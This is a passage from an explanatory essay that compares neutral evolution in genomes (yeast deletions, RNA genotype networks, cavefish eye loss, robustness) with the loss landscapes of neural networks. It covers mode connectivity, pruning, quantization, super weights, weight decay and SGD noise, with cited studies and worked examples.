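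Larger experiments fit this explanation. Draxler and colleagues cite earlier work in which high barriers separated the solutions of a network with three hidden units but disappeared when the network had more. Garipov and colleagues found that widening some layers of an image classifier reduced the remaining rise in loss along the connecting curves and shortened the curves relative to the straight line. By contrast, *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a network with only 136 weights, in which the low-loss valleys curved so sharply that the loss was much higher even between neighbouring steps on a path.

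In large networks, the connections can have more dimensions than a single path. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found low-loss regions with several dimensions that joined many separately trained networks.

### Straight lines as a stricter test

Researchers who look for a curved path between two solutions can adjust as many numbers as the network has weights, so their success is partly due to their own optimisation. Two solutions are linearly connected if the loss stays low along the straight line between them, where there is nothing to adjust.

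Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of an untrained image classifier on the same images in different random orders. In every case except a small network for handwritten digits, the error on the straight line between the trained copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. Training order alone could therefore lead identical networks to solutions that were not connected by a straight line of low error.

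The result changed when they trained a single network for a while before copying it. For a 20-layer classifier, copies made after 3% of training ended up linearly connected, meaning that the error on new images rose by less than two percentage points along the straight line between them. A 50-layer classifier trained on the much larger ImageNet collection needed 20%. Giving some of the copies a full training run after the split made no difference, so they weren't connected just because they had less time to move apart.

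On the training images, the 50-layer network took longer to reach this point, and another large network never reached it in the range Frankle and colleagues tested. Still, the linearly connected region a network ends up in seems to depend much more on chance events early in training than on later ones.

Separately trained networks may also look disconnected because their hidden units are in a different order. In the second version of the two-switch network, one hidden unit subtracts the second switch from the first, and the other subtracts the first from the second. If we average this network with a copy whose units are swapped, the weights into both units cancel, so the halfway network outputs 0 in every case. If we first reorder one network's units to match the other's, the two sets of weights are identical and there is no barrier.

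Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (*Git Re-Basin*, 2022) developed three ways to find a matching order of units in larger networks. They reported that reordering the units reduced the barrier to zero between classifiers trained separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. They argue that networks often have nearly a single low-loss basin if differences in unit order are ignored, but they also give a counterexample.

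Reordering may not always be needed. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that making networks wider steadily improved the merged network until it matched the originals, without reordering their units. One explanation, which *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) relays from other researchers, is that very wide networks can use largely separate directions within each layer, so a merged network keeps both computations and behaves like a combination of the two. If so, a low-loss line between two networks doesn't show that they found the same solution.

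### Results for transformers

Transformers have other symmetries besides the reordering of their units, as in GPT-2's attention heads. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotated the list of numbers that passes from layer to layer, which leaves the output unchanged if the surrounding weights rotate to match. They trained the rotation to lower the loss near the middle of the line between the two networks.

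For small image transformers on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.45 with learned reorderings alone, and to 0.00 with rotations. For a six-layer language model similar to GPT-2, it fell from 4.35 to 1.58 with reorderings and to 0.41 with rotations. A barrier of 0.41 means the typical probability of the correct next token is about a third lower at the worst point on the line.

In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the method to much larger language models and adjusted both networks instead of only one. They measured the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

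| Pair of models | Barrier before alignment | Barrier after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The two largest pairs have about the same number of weights but very different barriers, so size alone doesn't determine whether models connect. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, the random start and the details of optimisation also matter.

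The low barriers reported for Pythia also make the path look flatter than it is. Li and Shen trained the alignment on WikiText, and mixing in 10% of the second model lowered the WikiText loss well below that of either original model. The alignment probably fitted the mixture to WikiText as well as matching the two models. In the largest Pythia pair, the loss rises by about 0.48 from this low point to the middle of the line. Li and Shen report a barrier of 0.18 because they measure from the ends of the line.

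Low loss on WikiText didn't preserve the models' other abilities either. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia model with 1 billion weights answered 83.9% correctly. A merged model scored 35.5% without alignment and 64.4% with it. Li and Shen aligned the models with only a few hundred million tokens and suggest that more might help. So far, their experiments show a nearly level path for one kind of text, which is a much weaker result than a low-loss path for everything the models learned in training.

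### Walking along a network and building a path

A population has to move along its genotype network step by step, because mutations arise at random and their carriers must survive and reproduce at every step. It therefore usually cannot pass through a seriously harmful intermediate, even if a good genotype lies just beyond it. In simulations of RNA, Martijn Huynen, Peter Stadler and Fontana (1996) found that populations split into groups that drifted independently across a network while keeping the same structure. Populations can also drift towards the more robust parts of a network.

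During training, networks don't normally move along the paths that Garipov and Draxler found. Training takes each network from its random start to one end of a path, and researchers construct the path afterwards. Gradient descent on the full training set also doesn't push a network along a level path.

Researchers can make SGD explore nearby solutions, however. Garipov and colleagues took a trained network and continued training it with repeated cycles of larger and smaller steps, saving a copy whenever the steps were smallest. The saved networks differed enough that their combined predictions were more accurate than those of a single network. This process resembles a population's drift more than a constructed path does, although the researchers chose the step sizes to make the network move.

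Having many dimensions helps connect equally good solutions in both fields, because a change that is blocked in one direction may be possible in another. A longer RNA strand can mutate into more neighbouring sequences, and a wider neural network has more units that can substitute for one another. But RNA base pairing can still divide a genotype network into thousands of pieces, and a large barrier separates the OLMo models even though each has 7 billion weights.

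Connected solutions can also behave differently on new inputs. Draxler and colleagues found that any two of the larger networks they tested shared at most 70% of their misclassified test images, even though nearly level paths joined them. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of 50 networks along one path and got an error of 21.0% on new images, compared with 22.0% for the two ends combined. The networks in between must therefore have made some different mistakes from those at the ends, despite having almost the same training loss.

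## How much of a genome or a network can be removed?

Low-loss paths show that many weights can change together without harm. Removal is a harsher test, in which biologists delete a gene and check whether the organism still grows, and machine learning researchers set weights to zero and check whether the network still works. Selection or training may still have determined the missing part even when removing it changes little.

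### Deleting genes from yeast

In 2002 a consortium of laboratories released a collection of baker's yeast strains that each lack a single gene (*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome*). Yeast can lose any one of 4,772 genes and still grow (*Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection*). About 1,100 other genes are essential, so researchers study them in strains that have lost only one of the two copies (for example, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae Genes Involved in Survival of Heat Shock*). These figures imply that yeast survives about 81% of single-gene deletions in rich medium, a broth that supplies sugar, amino acids and most other things a cell needs.

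Rich medium makes some genes unnecessary. Yeast without the gene *HIS3* can't make the amino acid histidine, but it can still grow if the medium contains histidine. In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues tested the collection in more than 1,000 conditions, mostly drugs or other chemicals. They found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

That figure may overstate how many genes natural selection maintains, because each strain had over 1,000 chances to look abnormal and wild yeast never encounters many of the drugs. The 81% errs in the other direction because it includes strains that grow slowly. Growth tests can also miss disadvantages well below 1%, which selection would act on in a population of millions.

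### Genes that cover for each other

A gene can also be dispensable because another gene does the same job. If either of two enzymes can make an essential molecule, losing one does little harm but losing both is fatal. Geneticists call this fatal combination synthetic lethality. It is an extreme result of what *Chemical Genetics* describes as genetic buffering, in which other parts of a cell's networks compensate for a missing one.

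To find such pairs, researchers delete two genes from the same strain. If one deletion alone reduces growth to 90% of normal and the other to 80%, they expect the double deletion to reduce it to about 72% if the genes act independently. *Conserved rules govern genetic interaction degree across species* describes tests of about 5.4 million pairs. For more than 100,000 of them, or about 2%, the strain grew more or less than expected. Lethal pairs are rarer. *Mapping Genetically Compensatory Pathways from Synthetic Lethal Interactions in Yeast* counts 9,376 in a public database as of August 2007.

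Some pairs of genes are lethal to delete together, and even if such pairs are rare, they limit how many genes can be removed at once. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 genes, so if one pair in 1,000 is lethal, deleting all 1,000 genes would remove about 500 lethal pairs. Clyde Hutchison and colleagues ran into this problem while building a bacterium with a minimal genome. Some genes that had seemed dispensable individually could not be deleted together, and cells built from early designs failed to grow. By 2016, after several rounds of redesign, the team had reduced the genome from 901 genes to 473.

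### Setting weights to zero

The equivalent operation in a neural network is pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights that are already closest to zero.

A weight can be removable even when the loss constrains its value. Suppose that the two-input network has to output three times its first input, and that its second input is randomly 1 or −1 and unrelated to the answer. Training brings w₂ to 0, so pruning it doesn't change the loss, but changing it to 1 would raise the loss by 1. Conversely, if the second input is always 0, w₂ can take any value without affecting the loss, but magnitude pruning would keep it if it started at 100.

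Deleting a gene similarly tests only one of the ways it could change. Mice without the gene for the prion protein develop fairly normally, but some single-letter mutations in the human version cause fatal brain disease.

Magnitude is also a poor guide to how much a removal costs. In 1989 Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla proposed Optimal Brain Damage, which estimates the rise in the loss from removing a weight w as

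½ × h × w²,

where h is the curvature of the loss along that weight's axis. Suppose w₁ is 0.5 and its input is always 1 or −1, while w₂ is 2 and its input is always 0.01 or −0.01. If the inputs vary independently and the loss is the squared error, the curvatures are 2 and 0.0002. Removing w₁ would therefore cost 0.25 and removing w₂ only 0.0004, although w₂ is four times as large.

This estimate assumes that the slope of the loss is already close to zero, and it treats each weight separately. Suppose instead that the two inputs are always equal, both 1 or both −1, and that w₁ and w₂ are both 1.5. Removing either weight halves the output and raises the loss by 2.25, but increasing the other to 3 returns the loss to zero. Optimal Brain Surgeon, which Babak Hassibi and David Stork introduced in 1992, uses the full Hessian to find such adjustments and scores each weight by how much the loss still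 rises after them.

The full Hessian of a language model is too large to use, so SparseGPT, a method from 2023, works on one layer at a time. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) explains that SparseGPT runs a small sample of text through the model and uses the layer's inputs to estimate how much removing each weight would change the layer's output. It then adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. Another method, Wanda, needs less computation. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of its inputs, and it doesn't adjust the remaining weights.

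### The lottery ticket experiment

Weights that can be removed from a trained network may still have been useful during training. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin tested whether small image classifiers could have learned without them. They trained a network, removed some of its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values from before training, and trained again. After several rounds, networks with 10% to 20% of the original weights often matched the full network's accuracy. When Frankle and Carbin gave the remaining weights new random values instead, the networks learned more slowly and reached lower accuracy.

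They called the successful combinations of weights and starting values "winning tickets". For larger classifiers, Frankle and colleagues later had to reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training. The experiment shows that most of the weights do not need to be trained if researchers know which ones to keep. But the researchers identified those weights by training the full network, so the selection already contains information from the data.

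### What pruned language models lose

Pruning results for language models usually give the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token is one in five.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to prune Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. The paper's own method removes weights gradually and keeps training the rest, using an estimate similar to that of Optimal Brain Damage. The table gives perplexities on Wikipedia text, and the last column converts the gradual pruning results into a rise in the loss.

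| Weights removed | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, then training | Gradual pruning with training | Rise in loss, gradual pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 5.47 | 5.47 | 0 |
| 70% | 26.02 | 7.74 | 7.52 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 1,514 | 13.41 | 11.60 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 5,619 | 18.75 | 13.48 | 0.90 |
| 99% | Invalid result | 35.53 | 19.67 | 1.28 |

The removed weights clearly contributed to the model's predictions. Even with gradual pruning, removing 70% of the weights lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 18% to 13%. With the same method, the perplexity of Qwen2.5-32B, a newer and larger model, rose from 5.12 to 6.71 with 70% of its weights removed and to 21.85 with 99% removed.

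The additional training used 524 million tokens, enough for the surviving weights to partly compensate for the missing ones. At high sparsity, the result is perhaps better described as a new small network. Jang and colleagues found that their pruned models did only slightly better than ordinary models with about the same number of weights as remained after pruning.

Scores on other tasks fall too. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, used another gradual method to remove 90% of the weights of Llama 2 7B, and the model's average accuracy on seven tests dropped from 60.2% to 38.8%. After crude magnitude pruning, the model could not predict text but still scored 32.8%, so a model can get most of the 38.8% without that ability.

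Removing fewer weights can still substantially harm performance without retraining. When *S$^3$* (2026) removed two of every four consecutive weights from Qwen3-4B in a single pass, perplexity rose by 70% with the better of two methods. Larger models tolerate pruning better. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) removed whole components instead of scattered weights. At 50% pruning, average accuracy fell from 72.1% to 66.5% for Qwen3-32B, but from 65.4% to 47.6% for Qwen3-4B.

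### Rounding the weights

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Jang and colleagues quantized the weights that remained in their pruned Qwen3-8B models. Rounding to 8 bits left perplexity almost unchanged. Rounding to 4 bits raised it by 0.41 in the model that had lost 70% of its weights and by 0.18 in the one that had lost 90%.

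OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights stored in about 4.25 bits each. It had used this precision in the last phase of training so that the weights could adjust to the rounding.

These results measure how precisely the weights need to be set. A weight of 0.37 that can become 0.4 without harm may not be able to become 0 or −2. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 discards three quarters of the bits, but every weight may still matter. In 2024 Tanishq Kumar and colleagues found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more data, which fits the rise in the estimated learning coefficient during training.

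### Fine-tuning in a few dimensions

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually for a particular task. In 2021 Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues restricted this training to a few random directions in weight space, so that each adjustable number moved all the weights at once in fixed random proportions. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) report in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* that 200 such numbers were enough for the language model RoBERTa to reach 90% of the score of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. This standard is lenient because about two thirds of the pairs in the test do mean the same thing, so a model could score well by always answering yes.

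Geometry explains why so few numbers can suffice. In three-dimensional space, a random line almost always crosses a given plane, which is the set of solutions to one equation, but almost always misses a given line, which is the set of solutions to two. More generally, moving along d random directions can usually reach a flat set of solutions defined by d or fewer equations. Solutions in weight space form curved sets, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the sentence task adds few constraints to those RoBERTa already satisfies.

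LoRA, a widely used method, also restricts how the weights can change. For a matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 weights, it can train two narrow matrices with 32,768 numbers in total and add their product to the original 4.2 million weights. Subramanian and colleagues used LoRA on OLMo-1B, training 0.16% as many numbers as the model has weights, and the model's accuracy on school science questions rose from 60.7% to 66.9%. They also cite a 2026 experiment on reasoning in which 13 adjustable numbers were enough.

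Such experiments measure how many dimensions of change a pretrained network needs to learn a task. They don't show that the remaining dimensions can vary freely, because the network may still depend on the values that pretraining set along them.

### Single weights that a model cannot lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can ruin a language model with billions of weights.

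| Llama 7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Without one "super weight" | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |

The super weight multiplies a large value and produces an enormous one, which then passes through the rest of the model. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Restoring that value without the weight recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

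Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they list. Hidden units can be just as critical. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* (Qin, 2026) reports that disabling 3 to 10 of them can destroy a model's language ability.

Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In five other models, they removed two of the largest weights and saw almost no change. This test can't establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal, because the original method uses unusually large activations, not large weights, to find them. It does show again that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

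They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B by changing only the 4,096 weights they ranked as most important. Its accuracy on the science questions fell to 26.3%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same kind of layer raised accuracy to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison only once. Changing the weights a model depends on most may be a poor way to fine-tune it.

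A weight can also be indispensable without being fixed by the training objective. Because hidden units can be reordered, the training loss can't determine which position the super weight occupies. Multiplying the weight by a factor slightly above 1 even improved accuracy a little. Whether a weight can be removed is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the objective fixed it, since pruning can harmlessly remove weights that the objective did fix.

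### Uneven losses

Average accuracy can hide what a pruned network has lost. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) compared sets of 30 image classifiers, each set trained at a different level of pruning, on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet. The study looked for categories whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, and for test images where the most common label predicted by the 30 classifiers changed.

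| Compression | Accuracy | Categories affected unevenly | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

Testing 1,000 categories at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 50 by chance, so the 68 flagged at 30% pruning are weak evidence of harm. The 637 flagged at 90% pruning are far more than chance would produce. Some categories gained relative to the average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated.

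Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning hurts performance on unusual examples, but some of those examples had no clear right answer. Participants in an 85-person study judged that 59% of the sampled images whose predicted labels changed after pruning contained several objects, compared with 40% of the other images. The participants also judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the images with changed predictions, compared with 9% of the others. The unpruned classifiers were right on only about 40% of the images with changed predictions.

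Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023), in *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, found a similar pattern in language models and themselves drew the comparison with genomes. In one experiment, they removed the smallest 14% of Vicuna-7B's weights. The model's accuracy on exam questions fell when the prompt included no worked examples, but not when it included five. They argue that small weights, like DNA that codes for no protein, only appear to be junk.

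Yin and colleagues' comparison of small weights to noncoding DNA is apt, but it supports a weaker conclusion than their title suggests. Some noncoding DNA is constrained, but most of it shows no sign of constraint. Small weights could likewise include some that matter for difficult tasks and many that do nothing. Yin and colleagues also call the damage from pruning irreversible because fine-tuning didn't repair it. Jang and colleagues trained their pruned models for far longer and repaired much of the damage to perplexity, although the most heavily pruned models remained poor at school mathematics.

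A test can also be too small to reveal what a weight does. Suppose a group of weights raises the probability of the correct token from 1% to 90%, but only for one token in a million. Removing the group would raise the average loss by 0.0000045, and a test of 300,000 tokens would probably contain no case where the group mattered. A training run of 15 trillion tokens would contain about 15 million such cases. The weights would seem useless in the test, even though they were there because they lowered the training loss.

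## What sets the values that the objective leaves open?

Every position in a genome has a base, and every weight in a network has a value, even where changing it would not affect fitness or the training loss. In a genome, mutation and drift set most of these neutral bases and keep changing them. In a network trained by plain gradient descent, random initialization sets the unconstrained weights, because a weight whose derivative is always zero keeps its initial value.

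### Drift and frozen starting values

At a neutral site in human DNA, one letter replaces another about once every 80 million generations. Given enough time, two species will match at such a site only as often as expected by chance. The second weight of the two-input network, by contrast, keeps its starting value however long training lasts.

The starting weights also matter when the free direction is a curve. In the two-weight chain, gradient descent with very small steps keeps the difference between the squares of the weights constant. If the weights start at 1 and 2, their squares differ by 3, so they end at about 1.36 and 2.20, the only positive pair with a product of 3 and the same difference between squares. If they start at 2 and 1, they end at about 2.20 and 1.36.

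*Neural Mechanics* (2020) proves that symmetries of a network give rise to conserved quantities like this one when the training steps are infinitely small. In a ReLU network, as Zhao and colleagues note, such training conserves the difference between the squared sizes of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) cautions that symmetries and conserved quantities don't correspond as neatly as earlier work suggested. Real training steps are larger and change these quantities slightly. In the earlier example, the first step moves the weights from 1 and 2 to 1.16 and 2.08, which reduces the difference between their squares from 3 to about 2.98.

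### Weight decay

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. The usual method, AdamW, also multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step, whatever its gradient. This is weight decay. With a learning rate (step size) of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, the multiplier is 1 − 0.00003. After 100,000 steps, a free weight keeps

(1 − 0.00003)^100,000 ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 5%

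of its starting value.

In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found free weights that had decayed in this way in released language models. A language model has an input table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. If a token never occurs in the training text, the loss never depends on its row. In the open model OLMoE, 251 rows had shrunk to a length of less than a millionth, and none of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. Given the model's training settings, an unused row should have shrunk by a factor of roughly e^26. All but one of the 251 rows had lengths between 3.23 and 3.50 trillionths, which is consistent with that prediction. Decay shrinks every number in a row by the same factor, so the rows should still point in their random starting directions.

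Many models have a separate output table for calculating the probability of each token. Training constrains its rows even for tokens that never occur, because it has to push their probabilities down. Other models use a single table for both input and output. Liu and colleagues found near-zero rows for usable tokens in 67 of the 190 models they examined with separate tables, and in none of the 101 with a single table. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) had already proposed small input rows as a sign that a model had barely trained on a token.

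These leftover values can matter when the data change. When Liu and colleagues trained the language model Nemotron-3-Nano-4B further on Telugu text, some of the near-zero rows came into use and produced very large gradients. On about 20% of steps, these gradients made the standard procedure for limiting gradients overflow, which cancelled the whole update. This failure affects models that combine attention with certain alternatives to it, while ordinary transformers are mostly unaffected.

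Where the loss constrains a weight, the gradient normally counteracts weight decay. Developers adapting a larger Nemotron model to Indian languages accidentally removed this protection when they tried to freeze the existing rows of its vocabulary tables by setting their gradients to zero. AdamW's weight decay kept shrinking the rows. According to *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (2026), they drifted by about 4% in 8,000 steps and English scores fell to near-random levels, although the training loss looked normal. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, fell from 71.5% before this run to 34.0% after it. The drift may not be the only cause, since the developers were also training thousands of new output rows that competed with the old ones.

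Weight decay can also determine which of the solutions that fit equally well training reaches. In the two-weight chain, it gradually removes the difference between the weights' squares, which plain gradient descent would preserve. The weights move along the curve until they are nearly equal, at about 1.73 each, wherever they started.

### How cavefish lost their eyes

Some traits also degenerate when selection stops maintaining them. The Mexican tetra is a river fish with normal eyes, but several populations that colonised dark caves have lost theirs. Biologists have proposed three main explanations.

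The simplest is mutation. Damage to the genes that build an eye does no harm in the dark, so selection no longer removes it. At the neutral mutation rate used earlier, 0.00001 per generation, a given gene would stop working throughout the population after about 100,000 generations on average. With many genes at risk, the first loss would come sooner.

Losing its eyes also saves a fish energy. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision accounts for about 15% of a young tetra's resting energy use, so a blind fish may have an advantage where food is scarce. Finally, the loss may be a side effect. Yoshiyuki Yamamoto and colleagues reported in 2009 that stronger activity of a gene called *sonic hedgehog* gives cavefish more taste buds and larger jaws but makes their eyes degenerate. Selection for better feeding could therefore destroy the eyes even if having them were no disadvantage.

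In 2007, Meredith Protas and colleagues tried to separate selection from drift by crossing cave fish with river fish. Every cave variant they detected that affected eye size made the eyes smaller, while some of those affecting the number of pigment cells raised it and others lowered it. They concluded that selection had reduced the eyes and that drift might explain the loss of colour. But random damage to an eye is also much more likely to shrink it than to enlarge it, which weakens the argument.

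Weight decay most closely resembles natural selection against unused traits that are a burden to maintain, since it penalises a large weight whether or not the weight does anything. Ordinary training has no counterpart to random mutation, which would scramble an unused weight instead of shrinking it.

### Why populations gather on robust genotypes

Drift doesn't spread a population evenly over a genotype network, even when every genotype on it is equally fit. Suppose three genotypes form a chain, A–B–C, where mutations between adjacent genotypes are neutral and all others are lethal. A and C each have one neutral neighbour and B has two, for an average of 1.33.

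B loses fewer offspring to lethal mutations and gains mutants from both A and C, so it becomes more common than either. The shares stop changing when the total share of a genotype's neighbours, divided by the genotype's own share, is the same for all three. If A and C each have a share of a and B has a share of b, then b/a = 2a/b, so b is √2 times a. The shares of A, B and C are therefore 29.3%, 41.4% and 29.3%, and the average organism has 1.41 neutral neighbours.

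Van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen (1999), in *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness*, derived the general rule. It uses a table with a row and a column for each genotype, containing 1 where two genotypes are neighbours and 0 elsewhere. The table's largest eigenvalue is the average number of neutral neighbours, and the matching eigenvector gives each genotype's share of the population. As long as the other mutations are much worse than neutral, neither result depends on the mutation rate or on how harmful those mutations are.

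They tested the rule on simulated RNA strands of 18 letters, using a network of 51,028 sequences that fold into the same structure. The average sequence on this network has 12.0 neutral neighbours out of a possible 54, but the rule predicts an average of 15.7 in an evolving population. Simulated populations of 10,000 reached that value whether they started from a sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or one with 24.

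The effect depends on having many genotypes in the population at once. When population size times mutation rate is far below 1, almost all individuals have the same genotype. The population then moves across the network one mutation at a time and, in the long run, spends equal time at every genotype. With 10,000 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.00001 per gene, the product is 0.1, so the effect should be negligible for a single gene. In the RNA simulations, the effect reached full strength only when the product was about 500.

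*Fundamental Properties of the Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (Altenberg, 2015) proves that populations become more robust than the network's average if mutations are equally likely in both directions. If mutation favours genotypes with few neutral neighbours, the population can end up less robust than average. Robustness can't evolve if a mutant's genotype is unrelated to its parent's, as in the house-of-cards model, because the offspring of robust parents are then no safer than any others.

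A genotype's own neighbours don't fully determine how common it becomes either. In Altenberg's example, 64 genotypes form a chain with a lethal one at the end. Of the 63 others, 62 have only neutral neighbours, yet their shares of the population vary by a factor of 20, rising with distance from the lethal genotype. He also doubts that such calculations apply to whole genomes, which have far more possible sequences than any population could contain.

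At high mutation rates, robustness to mutations can outweigh the disadvantage of copying more slowly. Claus Wilke and colleagues showed this in 2001 with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with random errors. They paired programs that had evolved at a low mutation rate with slower-copying ones that had evolved at a high rate. The faster copiers won when the two competed at low mutation rates but lost at high ones. They called this effect "survival of the flattest".

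For example, suppose a fast program makes four copies of itself and 90% of mutations ruin a copy, while a slow program makes three copies and 30% of mutations ruin a copy. With an average of 0.1 mutations per copy, the fast program leaves 3.7 working copies and the slow program leaves 2.9. With an average of one mutation per copy, the fast program leaves 1.6 and the slow program leaves 2.2.

### Noise in gradient descent

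SGD's noise can't move a weight like w₂, whose derivative is zero for every example, whereas genetic drift changes neutral sites most freely. SGD's noise can, however, move a network along other kinds of flat valley.

Suppose the loss is ½h(x)y², where h(x) is always positive. The loss is zero whenever y is 0, so the solutions form a valley along the x-axis, and h is the curvature across it. If y stays at exactly 0, x never moves, but training on small batches keeps shifting y slightly to either side. The derivative of the loss with respect to x is ½h′(x)y², where h′ is the slope of h. Since y² is positive on both sides, the resulting changes in x don't cancel, and gradient descent moves x towards smaller values of h, where the valley is flatter.

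For example, if h(x) = 1 + x², x starts at 2, and y fluctuates with a typical size of 0.1, then the derivative with respect to x averages 2 × 0.01 = 0.02. With a learning rate of 0.01, x falls by only 0.0002 on the first step. If the noise stays the same size, x will be about 0.74 after 10,000 steps.

Most of the mathematical theory covers label noise, random errors that researchers add to the correct answers at each training step. In *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019), Guy Blanc and colleagues described how a network trained this way first fits the data, then moves slowly among the zero-loss solutions, lowering a second quantity that the noise determines. Damian, Ma and Lee proved in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) that training ends near a point where the sum of the loss and a penalty on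 sharp minima has zero slope. Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora showed the same year that the length of the slow phase is proportional to the inverse square of the learning rate, so halving the rate quadruples the number of steps.

The two-weight chain illustrates the slow phase. Suppose the weights start at 1 and 3, which fit the data perfectly, and the correct answer, 6, is randomly replaced by 5 or 7 at each step. The errors push the product of the weights up and down around 3, and each step also slightly reduces the difference between their squares. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weights reach about 1.5 and 2.0 after 100,000 steps. They are moving toward 1.73 each, the pair on the curve where the loss is flattest.

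Ordinary training data contain some noise of this kind, since the same words can continue in different ways. But the noise needn't lead to flat solutions. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) analysed deep linear networks and concluded that SGD moves towards solutions where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. These are also the flattest solutions if the labels for every output are equally noisy, but SGD can move to sharper ones if some outputs have noisier labels than others.

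For example, a network might have one noisy output, one exact output, and a hidden unit that only the exact output needs. Errors in the noisy output still make the weight from this unit to that output fluctuate, in proportion to the unit's activity. SGD can reduce the fluctuations by making the unit less active and increasing its weight into the exact output to compensate. The network computes the same function, but its weights are now lopsided, like 0.1 and 30 in the chain, and the minimum is sharper. Xu and colleagues also found that uneven noise led to sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks, including transformers. When they tested the mechanism by switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent, the sharpening stopped.

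Experiments also suggest that SGD doesn't sample low-loss weights evenly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of weight space gives each combination of training loss and test performance. In most of their tasks, the most common kind of solution at a given low training loss did better on new data than the solutions SGD found. The networks had at most about a million weights, and the gap disappeared in the widest ones.

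Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, trained four small networks on images of handwritten digits, using both SGD and a method that also estimates curvature. They stopped each run when its loss on test images was lowest, and the two methods did about equally well on those images. But the solutions found by the curvature method were further apart than those found by SGD, with higher loss barriers between them. The training method therefore partly determines which of many similarly good solutions a network reaches.

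Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, directly connect this noise to neutral drift. They consider an algorithm that tries random changes to a network's weights and keeps the best one. With very small changes and unlimited tries, the best change points in the same direction as gradient descent. With fewer tries (a smaller population), chance alters the direction, and they compare this effect to the noise from small batches. With 20 tries per step, the algorithm trained a network with 9,854 weights to recognise handwritten digits with over 60% accuracy after 800 steps.

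They also borrow an interpretation of flatness from biology, where a flat fitness peak means a genotype tolerates mutations. In their experiments, networks at flatter minima coped better with corrupted images but didn't learn new digits faster. They suggest that flatness reflects redundancy, with several features of an image supporting the same answer. The evidence is limited because they trained the flattest network with randomly deleted inputs and hidden units, which directly teaches it to tolerate corruption.

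### Which weights lower the loss?

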